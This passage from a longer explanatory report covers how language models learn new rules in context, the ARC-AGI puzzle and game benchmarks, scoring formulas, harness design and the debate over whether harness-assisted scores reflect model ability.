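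Training can also produce such a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer only to make accurate predictions on newly generated random regression tasks, each with ten examples. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs from a different range than it had trained on. Its weights also matched the hand-built ones, once the researchers accounted for different weights that compute the same function. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why by proving that, for this kind of data, the best possible single layer of this type carries out one step of gradient descent.

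Deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by also adjusting the data between steps. Other researchers have proved that transformers can run more elaborate statistical methods, including ridge regression, on the examples in their input. But *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), which reviews some of these results, questions whether ordinary attention is suitable for general tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their finding to explain only part of what happens in large models, which also use simpler methods, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Nobody has shown that a language model solves ARC puzzles by gradient descent in its layers.

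### How varied the training has to be

The layer above was trained on an unlimited variety of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of limiting that variety. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M regression rules, with fresh examples each time, and then tested the transformers on rules outside that set. Each rule was a list of eight numbers, and the transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples of it.

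This setting is useful because there are two ideal strategies, and their predictions can be calculated exactly. A memoriser assumes that every task follows one of the M training rules. It scores each rule by how well it fits the examples and predicts with the weighted average:

ŵ = Σ πᵢwᵢ, where πᵢ is proportional to exp(−(squared error of rule i) ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A generaliser assumes only that the eight numbers come from a bell curve, and its best method is ridge regression:

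ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the only training rules were y = 2x and y = 5x, the new rule is y = 3x, and the examples are (1, 3), (2, 6) and (−1, −3). With σ² = 0.25, the memoriser estimates a slope of 2.00 because 2 fits the examples better than 5, and further examples only raise the probability it assigns to 2. Ridge regression gives 2.88 and gets closer to 3 with each example.

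With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on rules they had trained on and poorly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, they moved towards ridge regression. More examples of the same rules made the network better at new ones only above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and made it more of a memoriser when there were fewer rules than that.

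This is surprising because memorising gives a lower training loss at any finite number of rules. A network above the threshold fits its training rules slightly less well than it could, which lets it handle new ones. Larger networks needed more rules to cross the threshold, presumably because they can memorise more. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. A bigger model trained on the same narrow set of tasks may therefore be worse at learning new ones, which gives some support to Chollet's view that scale alone doesn't produce adaptability.

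*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including a game of guessing the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers trained on a narrow range of linear rules learned a specialised method, but those trained on a wide enough range learned one that worked for all linear rules. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse training can extend success to regions that had zero probability in training, and reports the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

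In the regression experiments, though, a "new" task is just another linear rule, and a network that has learned linear rules won't necessarily handle curved ones. ARC rules don't vary along a few numerical dimensions, so nobody can say how many training puzzles a model would need to reach the equivalent threshold, or whether there is a single threshold.

### What is left of the claim that frozen models cannot adapt

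These results refute the strict form of the claim, since the frozen networks contained procedures for learning new rules from examples. The weaker claim that training determines which learning procedure a network contains still holds. A network trained with too little variety ends up with a procedure that only selects among familiar rules. The two kinds of network behave differently only on tasks that none of the familiar rules fits.

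A network's depth also limits how much it can learn in a single pass. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer carries out one step of learning, so a network with 50 layers can take at most 50 steps. Trying a rule, finding that it fails on the third demonstration and starting again could easily take more. A model can get around this limit by generating text, since each token requires another pass through all the layers, and later passes can use the earlier tokens.

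### Chain of thought as a program for one task

If a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, as Chollet and colleagues suggest, the program for the coloured-corner puzzle, where the blue shape with the most cells takes the colour of the corner cell, might have these steps:

1. List the blue shapes in each demonstration with their cell counts: 3 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 4.
2. Note which one changed colour: the 3, the 4 and the 4.
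3. Conclude that the larger count always changes, and that the new colour matches the corner.
4. Count the shapes in the test input: 5 and 6.
5. Recolour the shape with 6 cells orange.

Each line in a chain of thought uses results from earlier lines, as in a computer program, and the model writes this sequence only after it receives the puzzle. In ARC Prize's analysis of o3, Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small "vector programs". In his account, an ordinary model fetches the program that best matches the prompt and runs it, whereas a reasoning model combines several into a new program by writing a chain of thought. He offered this as a mental model, and it isn't based on inspecting the network.

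Base models can write steps too, but they often write poor ones and seldom notice a mistake. Developers improve this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several chains for the same problem, the software marks each final answer, and an update makes the successful chains more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. In a common version, the change to the weights θ is proportional to:

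Σ (rₖ − r̄) ∇ log p(chain k)

Here rₖ is the reward for chain k, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ log p(chain k) is the direction to move the weights to make that chain more probable. If two of eight chains are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. The update pushes the probability of each correct chain up with a strength of 0.75 and that of each wrong chain down with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training works best on problems the model can sometimes solve.

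The reward depends only on the final answer, so the developers don't have to specify what good reasoning looks like. If reasoning chains that include checking end in correct answers more often, training makes checking more common. The weights are frozen again before the model is given a new ARC puzzle. Training gives the model a general habit of working through problems, which it then applies to the puzzle.

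### From one chain to a search

A model may follow a wrong idea to the end of a single chain of reasoning. Reasoning systems reduce this risk in three ways, which together amount to searching for a good chain.

Sampling means producing many chains for the same problem. If one chain has a 10% chance of being right, six independent chains have a 47% chance of including a right answer (1 − 0.9⁶), and a thousand almost certainly include one. But the system still has to pick out the right answer. A majority vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. Otherwise, the system needs some way to judge the candidates.

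Models can check their own work within a chain of thought, and Chollet and colleagues give examples from ARC puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 identified a requirement that its solution failed to meet and wrote, "I need to re-examine the box configuration". QwQ 32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, produced the hypothesis that each input row appears three times in the output, followed by a question about how that fitted with the rest.

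When a check fails, the model backtracks by returning to an earlier point and taking another route. The abandoned route stays in the context window, where it can stop the model from repeating the mistake but can also distract it.

In this search, the same kind of network that proposes a plan also carries it out and evaluates the result, without the exact check that running code provides. Chollet warned that these evaluations might be wrong on unfamiliar material, where nothing outside the model corrects them.

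It is also hard to determine when a model should stop reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task, about 1,400 times the 96 that Gemini 3 Pro needed. Those 96 tokens are roughly a paragraph, enough to state a rule and apply it but not to try many alternatives, so Gemini 3 Pro probably found the rule almost at once. Chollet and colleagues say that higher reasoning settings tend to produce longer chains of reasoning even when the task doesn't need them.

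### The turning point in December 2024

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1 than GPT-4o. A preview of its successor, o3, then came close to human performance. ARC Prize tested it on the 100 semi-private tasks at two settings:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
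| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version. They use the later price of a related model, o3-pro. When Chollet and colleagues introduced ARC-AGI-2, they instead put the costs at about $200 and $20,000. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the higher-compute setting generated more chains of about the same length. If the samples were separate attempts, the extra 11.8 points came from sampling and selection rather than from learning more about each puzzle, at about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation. The initial 75.7% is the more impressive result, since GPT-4o scored only 5% on the same set by answering directly.

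OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training before announcing the result. The jump from 5% to 75.7% therefore combines the effects of reasoning and practice on ARC. Chollet nevertheless called it a genuine breakthrough, and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. A few months later, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that systems like the o3 preview had gone from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, though very inefficiently. Even at the expensive setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find easy.

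### Scores and costs since then

The gap initially returned with ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, by mid-2025 the released version of o3, which differs from the preview, had scored 6.5% on it, and DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, had scored 1.3%. Writing a long chain of thought was clearly not enough to do well on the test. ARC Prize argued that "log-linear" scaling would not beat it and that AI needed new adaptation algorithms or entirely new systems.

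Models had nearly solved it within about a year. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Chollet and colleagues. The last two rows come from ARC Prize's list of results, which has no cost column.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high), as released | Mid-2025 | – | – | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 68% | About $1 | About 16% | $2–4 |
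| GPT-5 | 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | – | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 2026 | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | – | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task. The o3 preview had cost an estimated $4,560 per task for almost the same score, so the price fell by a factor of nearly 7,000 in about a year and a half. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by commercial standards, had reached 87.5%.

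Ten entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no entry scores higher. This ceiling may mean that the remaining items are ambiguous or contain errors, in which case the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Longer thinking by the same model explains little of the rise. Moving Opus 4.8 from the low to the medium setting raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 62.2% to 71.7%, but the high setting added only 0.4 points. On ARC-AGI-1, the maximum setting cost more than twice as much as the high one and added half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. The large gains came with new models, and so from whatever the companies changed in training or design. ARC Prize was therefore right that more computation alone would not beat ARC-AGI-2. It is much harder to tell from the scores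 whether the companies found new ways to adapt or mainly trained on more relevant material.

### Learning, or a longer computation?

Chollet counts a chain of thought as adaptation because the model assembles a new program for the task. A sceptic can reply that the same frozen function produces each token, so the model learns no more than a calculator does when it works through a long division. On this view, reinforcement learning did all the adapting beforehand, and the model merely runs the resulting procedure for longer.

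Both descriptions can be true of the same system, since a fixed procedure can be a procedure for learning. But they suggest different results in experiments that compare the right things.

If one long chain of reasoning beats many short ones that use the same total number of tokens, the model may have learned a new rule as it reasoned, or the problem may just require calculations to happen in order, as in long division. A better experiment would let a model solve a puzzle with an invented rule, remove the demonstration pairs, and give it a new test grid with only its own notes. If it solves the grid, the notes contain the rule. Replacing them with equally long notes from another puzzle would show how much of the success comes from their content and how much from the extra tokens. A model that has learned the rule should also need fewer tokens for a second puzzle that uses it.

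Results from the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to this kind of comparison. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with its earlier state preserved and no separate reasoning phase than at its highest reasoning setting with only selected notes. Both runs used the same weights, and the better one cost slightly less, so what the model retained mattered more than how long it reasoned. In a game, however, the retained state includes observations that the model cannot recover by reasoning longer. In a grid puzzle, the demonstrations remain available throughout and a chain of thought adds no outside information, so whether the model learns a rule or computes it from the examples depends partly on how learning is defined.

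How far the procedure reaches is an empirical question. Raventós and colleagues could tell whether a model had memorised or generalised because they knew every rule in the training data and could calculate what each strategy would predict for a new one. An equivalent test for reasoning models would keep whole families of rules out of training and measure how quickly success falls as puzzles become less like the familiar ones. Chollet and colleagues expect it to fall fairly quickly. They accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know, but only where training has covered the broader domain.

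## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

A solver of grid puzzles has all the evidence about the rule from the start, but a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has almost none and can get more only by making moves and watching what happens. The player therefore has to decide what to try as well as what to conclude, and each experiment uses up a move.

### What a player sees and can do

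Each game appears as a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of move (five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell), and many games use only some of them. After each move the player gets a new frame, or a short series of frames if something moves across the screen. The player can then think for as long as they want before the next move. Nobody tells the player what the colours stand for, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

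Each game has at least six levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next. The first level serves as a tutorial, and random moves sometimes solve it, as they do once in 355 attempts in the game code-named ls20. Later levels combine what the player has already learned with new mechanics.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game called g50t. The player can rewind, which creates a "ghost" that repeats the path the player just took. Some switches stay open only while something holds them, so the player has to walk to the switch, rewind and leave the ghost to repeat the walk. Later levels need several ghosts, which move and teleport towards different switches. A player who sees rewinding only as a way to undo mistakes will get stuck.

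*ARC-AGI-3* sets out the rules that the ARC Prize Foundation's game designers followed. The games draw on core knowledge, as the earlier puzzles did, and on simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Except in the tutorials, a player acting at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

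### How the score works

The score compares an AI system's moves with people's, one level at a time. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the system takes a moves, the level score is:

S = min((h ÷ a)², 1.15)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 moves. A system that also takes 30 scores 100%. With 40 moves it scores 56%, and with 60 it scores 25%. With 20 moves it would score 225%, but the cap reduces this to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the results. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the baseline, or 150 moves here, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%, as do Fox and colleagues.)

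The designers squared the ratio because a system that took twice as many moves as a person would otherwise still get half marks. They also gave later levels more weight. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, which makes 21 units in a game of six levels. If a system finishes the first four levels with scores of 115%, 100%, 56% and 25%, its score for the game is:

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.56 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21 = 27.8%

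A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6%, so extra speed on the early levels cannot make up for missing the last ones.

Only moves in the game affect the score, so a system can reason, write notes or run code for as long as its budget allows without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation it uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

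The kind of system that could succeed depended heavily on whether the organisers counted moves. Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview competition with StochasticGoose, a small network that scored 12.58% by learning which moves changed the frame and then searching through those moves. This brute-force method collapsed once the organisers began to score action efficiency, and its developer, Dries Smit, later discussed the reasons with Tim Scarfe.

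### The human baseline

To set the baselines, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. The participants had no instructions and could try each game only once. Half the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

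The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. (If the number of completions is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts.) The baseline leaves out people who gave up or got stuck, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player, not a typical person. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The pseudonymous forum user momom2 estimated 40% to 80% from the published graphs.

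momom2 also called the contrast between games that are "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", which means selecting data until they give the desired result. This is partly fair. The foundation kept only games that people had solved, so the 100% was guaranteed. But that selection doesn't explain why the best AI systems at the time could barely play them.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

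When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on the semi-private games, which *ARC-AGI-3* gives as 0.50% and Zeng and colleagues as 0.51%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A system that finished only the tutorial level of a six-level game, at the human pace, would score 4.8%. An average of 0.5% could mean that Opus 4.6 finished the tutorial at that pace in about one game in ten, or that it finished every tutorial but took about three times as many moves as people.

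*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still only 1.5% by the end of June. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, Karten, Faisal and ARC Prize. The "standard" column covers runs on the foundation's own harness. The "provider adapter" column covers runs that used the model developer's system for preserving the model's state between moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider adapter |
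|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%. It must be the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard one.)

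Models that do well on the grid puzzles can still do badly on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Both models can work out a complicated rule from a few examples, so in the games they probably struggle to explore, to find the goal or to keep track of what they have learned over a long run.

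### What the model keeps between moves

The weights of all these models stayed frozen during play, so anything a model learned about a game had to be stored in the text or other state that the harness carried from one move to the next.

The first explanation for the low scores was poor reasoning. After studying 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the foundation attributed their scores of under 1% to recurring reasoning errors, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The study prompted OpenAI to examine how GPT-5.6 Sol played, and its researchers blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness.

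They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 frames.

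OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned for less time before each move because it could build on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear which mattered more. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the gain may come from restoring the format used in training.

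The Decoder ranked GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 by comparing this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unsound because the public games are easier, and the official leaderboard, which lists Opus 5's score, excludes them.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September covered the semi-private games, with both harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost in $1,000s, standard harness | Cost in $1,000s, provider adapter |
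|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. The scores were all within 3.2 points of one another, and the best wasn't at the highest setting. With the standard harness, the model scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game from its notes on every move, and more effort helps it do this better. This doesn't explain why the model scored twice as high with no separate reasoning as at low effort, and ARC Prize offers no explanation either.

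More effort also made the runs cheaper, except at the low setting of the standard harness. A player who understands the game finishes it in fewer moves, and the developer pays for each move.

### Notes in a private shorthand

With the standard harness, Astra had to choose what to write down for later, and it invented a compact notation. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are colours, and the plan lists the changes in the order to make them. In another game it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. ARC Prize had seen other models take such notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

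A frozen model can store a newly learned rule in its notes and use it later. But it has to choose what to write down before it has learned all the game's rules, so it may leave out a detail that matters 50 moves later.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Frontier models tended either to never work out the mechanics or, once they had, to play about as efficiently as people. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in the games they solved.

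The move count includes both exploring the game and carrying out the solution, so it doesn't establish that Astra discovers rules twice as fast as people. A person who understands how a maze works may still take a longer route through it than a model that plans carefully. Astra's lead might come mostly from better planning after it had learned the rules. Separating learning from planning would require counting the moves each player made before understanding the game, and it is hard to observe when that understanding occurs.

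### Writing the game as a program

Some harnesses let the model write code, so it can turn its understanding of a game into a world model, a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and a move. This resembles program search on static puzzles, except that the solver tests its program on its own record of play instead of on demonstration pairs.

Suppose a model writes a function to test whether the right-arrow key moves a blue block one cell to the right. It runs its 20 moves so far through the function and compares the predicted frames with the real ones. At move 14 the function puts the block on top of a grey cell, but in the game the block stayed where it was. After the model adds a rule that grey cells are solid, all 20 frames match. It can then search for a winning sequence in its program and play that sequence in the game. Only moves in the real game are scored, so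 a good world model lets the AI explore with little effect on its score.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, call this kind of correction "counterexample-guided inductive synthesis". They contrast it with training a deep network to predict the environment, which takes much more data and transfers poorly to situations unlike those in training.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, follows this plan closely. Before writing any rules, the model decides which parts of the frame are objects and which of their properties to track. To plan, it uses a tool that tries all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences and so on. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same public games with the official harness.

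Repeated attempts helped raise these figures. If the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Scores vary a lot between runs, so keeping the better one can raise the average a lot. When Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through all the public games five times with their own harness, it averaged 41.2%, but taking the best of the five attempts at each game gave 60.1%.

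Fox and colleagues' harness, PRO-LONG, is much simpler than Schema. After each move, it appends the move number, the level, the model's plan, the move and the resulting frame to a text file. It never summarises or deletes anything. The file can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than a model could read at once, so the model searches it with ordinary programming tools. For example, it might look up every move that changed the score, or run the whole history through a simulator it has written.

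With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves per game, the same coding tools without the log scored 24.0%, compared with 41.2% for the full system. The model without the log could write its own notes, and it spent most of its tool calls managing files. Fox and colleagues also gave the model the log but varied the tools it could use:

- It scored 23.1% when it could only read the file.
- Text search raised this to 27.2%.
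- The ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%.
- The ability to write and edit files raised it to the full 41.2%.

A complete log therefore helped very little without a good way to search it. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from analysing the log with code. In the game m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the model wrote a simulator without being told to and found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. The log made little difference in games where the current frame shows nearly everything that matters.

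PRO-LONG scored almost as well as more elaborate harnesses and cost much less. With the same limit of 500 moves, and counting the better of two attempts at each game, it scored 82.1% using Fable 5, while Schema scored 84.4% using about four times as many tokens. With a limit of 2,000 moves, PRO-LONG's best-of-two score was 97.4%, and the runs cost $1,750. These results are all from the public games. Fox and colleagues also acknowledge that two of the models they tested came out after ARC-AGI-3, which may have given those models an advantage.

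ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG and found that the model built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. These programs recorded what the model had learned in a form people could read and run.

### Small models under competition limits

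Competition entries run offline on the private games, so they cannot call a commercial model. The leading entry in June 2026 was The Duck, from Tufa Labs. It used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and treated each game as a coding problem.

According to ARC Prize, the harness turns the game state into Python variables. The model reasons, runs some code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats this until the game ends. It can examine the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a tool that zooms in on one region, and it chooses among these as needed. The harness keeps deleting the oldest messages so that the context window doesn't fill up.

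Tufa Labs found that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised, and credited its progress to better base models and the use of images. The second- and third-place entries also used images. Both showed pictures of the game to Google's Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, which chose a move without writing code. The third-place system could also generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run did not use this feature.

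According to Faisal, Tufa Labs had won the competition by December with a score of 72.56%. The winning entry may differ considerably from the June version of The Duck. Its score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but the two scores come from different sets of hidden games, and Tufa Labs had spent months building a system for this particular test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, and nobody claimed it.

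### Does the score belong to the model or to the system?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, with Astra scoring 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. Both scores are correct, and the dispute is about which one measures Astra's ability to learn a new game.

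The ARC Prize Foundation initially planned to use no special harness for official scores, because it held that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with each new kind of task. People, by comparison, play the games at the test centre without tools or briefing. The foundation also worried that a harness could contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

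The foundation also tested harnesses whose developers had worked with only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). With an early version of Fox and colleagues' harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87, but it scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its example doesn't really support this, because the developers had used neither TR87 nor BP35, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another.

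A stronger model made progress on BP35 too. Fox and colleagues' 97.4% with Fable 5 is an average over 25 games, and no game can score more than 100%. Even if Fable 5 had perfect scores on the other 24, it must have scored at least 35% on BP35. PRO-LONG provided the record and the tools, but using them on that game took a more capable model.

OpenAI counters that its settings are not specific to ARC-AGI-3, since it uses the same ones in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. momom2 had already compared a ban on harnesses to forbidding chains of thought on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation itself expected the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of commercial models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3.

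Chollet has since accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he approves of general-purpose settings, provided the company did not design them for this test and offers them to all its API customers. He acknowledges that results are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

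Chollet seems to draw the line in the right place. Retained reasoning gives a model its own earlier thoughts, which contain no human advice about the games. A harness that tells the model to identify objects, write a simulator and search for a plan contains such advice, even if it never mentions a particular game. By this standard, the provider adapter's 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra, while Zeng and colleagues deserve part of the credit for Schema's 98.98%.

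The standard score of 62.7% is also a flawed measure of Astra's "real" ability, because the standard setup discards most of the state Astra carries forward, and with it much of what Astra has learned about the game. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would play badly too. The score measures a narrower skill, which is how well Astra chooses what to write down. The adapter does have a disadvantage, because outsiders cannot see the state it preserves. ARC Prize can confirm that Astra plays well with the adapter, but it can read what Astra has learned about a game only from the notes.

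Better models and better memory have both raised scores substantially. On the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose by 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The adapter added another 37, so the new model accounts for only part of the 92-point difference between Sol's 7.78% and Astra's 99.9%. NVIDIA reports a larger gain from the surrounding system, with its AVO agent raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

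### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same state always has the same result. This matters a great deal for methods that write a game as code. In the example with the blue block, one wrong prediction was enough to prove the program incomplete. If the block sometimes slipped at random, the model would need many more observations to determine whether a mismatch came from a missing rule or from chance.

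The games are also closed-ended, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. A new level begins when the player reaches the goal, but many practical problems have no such signal of success. Nothing in a game changes while the model reasons or runs a simulation, and that time doesn't affect the score. ARC Prize accepts that the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

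NetHack, an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, is a harsher test. The dungeon is different each time, a game can take more than 10,000 moves, and death is permanent. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row and counted only the best one. They scored it by how often people who get that far go on to win. The score averaged 24.5% when PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next, compared with 13.5% without the log. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, so most of the gain came from experience in earlier games. However, NetHack's rules and strategy are well known, and language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about them, so the result is better evidence of learning from failure than of discovering unfamiliar rules.

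## Learning from reward on one problem, and keeping what is learned

Training on demonstration pairs works because each ARC task comes with a few correct answers. An open problem in mathematics has none, and nor does the job of making a program run faster than any existing version. However, software can often score an attempt at such a problem, for instance by checking a proof or timing a program. Reinforcement learning at test time uses these scores to change the model's weights while it works on the problem:

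1. The model writes a batch of attempts.
2. A verifier scores each attempt.
3. An update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next batch.

Developers train reasoning models with the same kind of update, but on a large collection of problems before release. Here the model trains on the problem it has to solve. A refinement loop with frozen weights also builds on earlier attempts, but only by putting them in the prompt.

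The difficulty is getting a useful score, because the model learns nothing when every attempt fails, as may well happen with a hard proof.

### Training on easier versions of the problem

One solution is to practise on related problems that the model can sometimes solve. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier mastered chess and Go. In the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof trained by proving or disproving millions of problems. During the contest, it generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those too.

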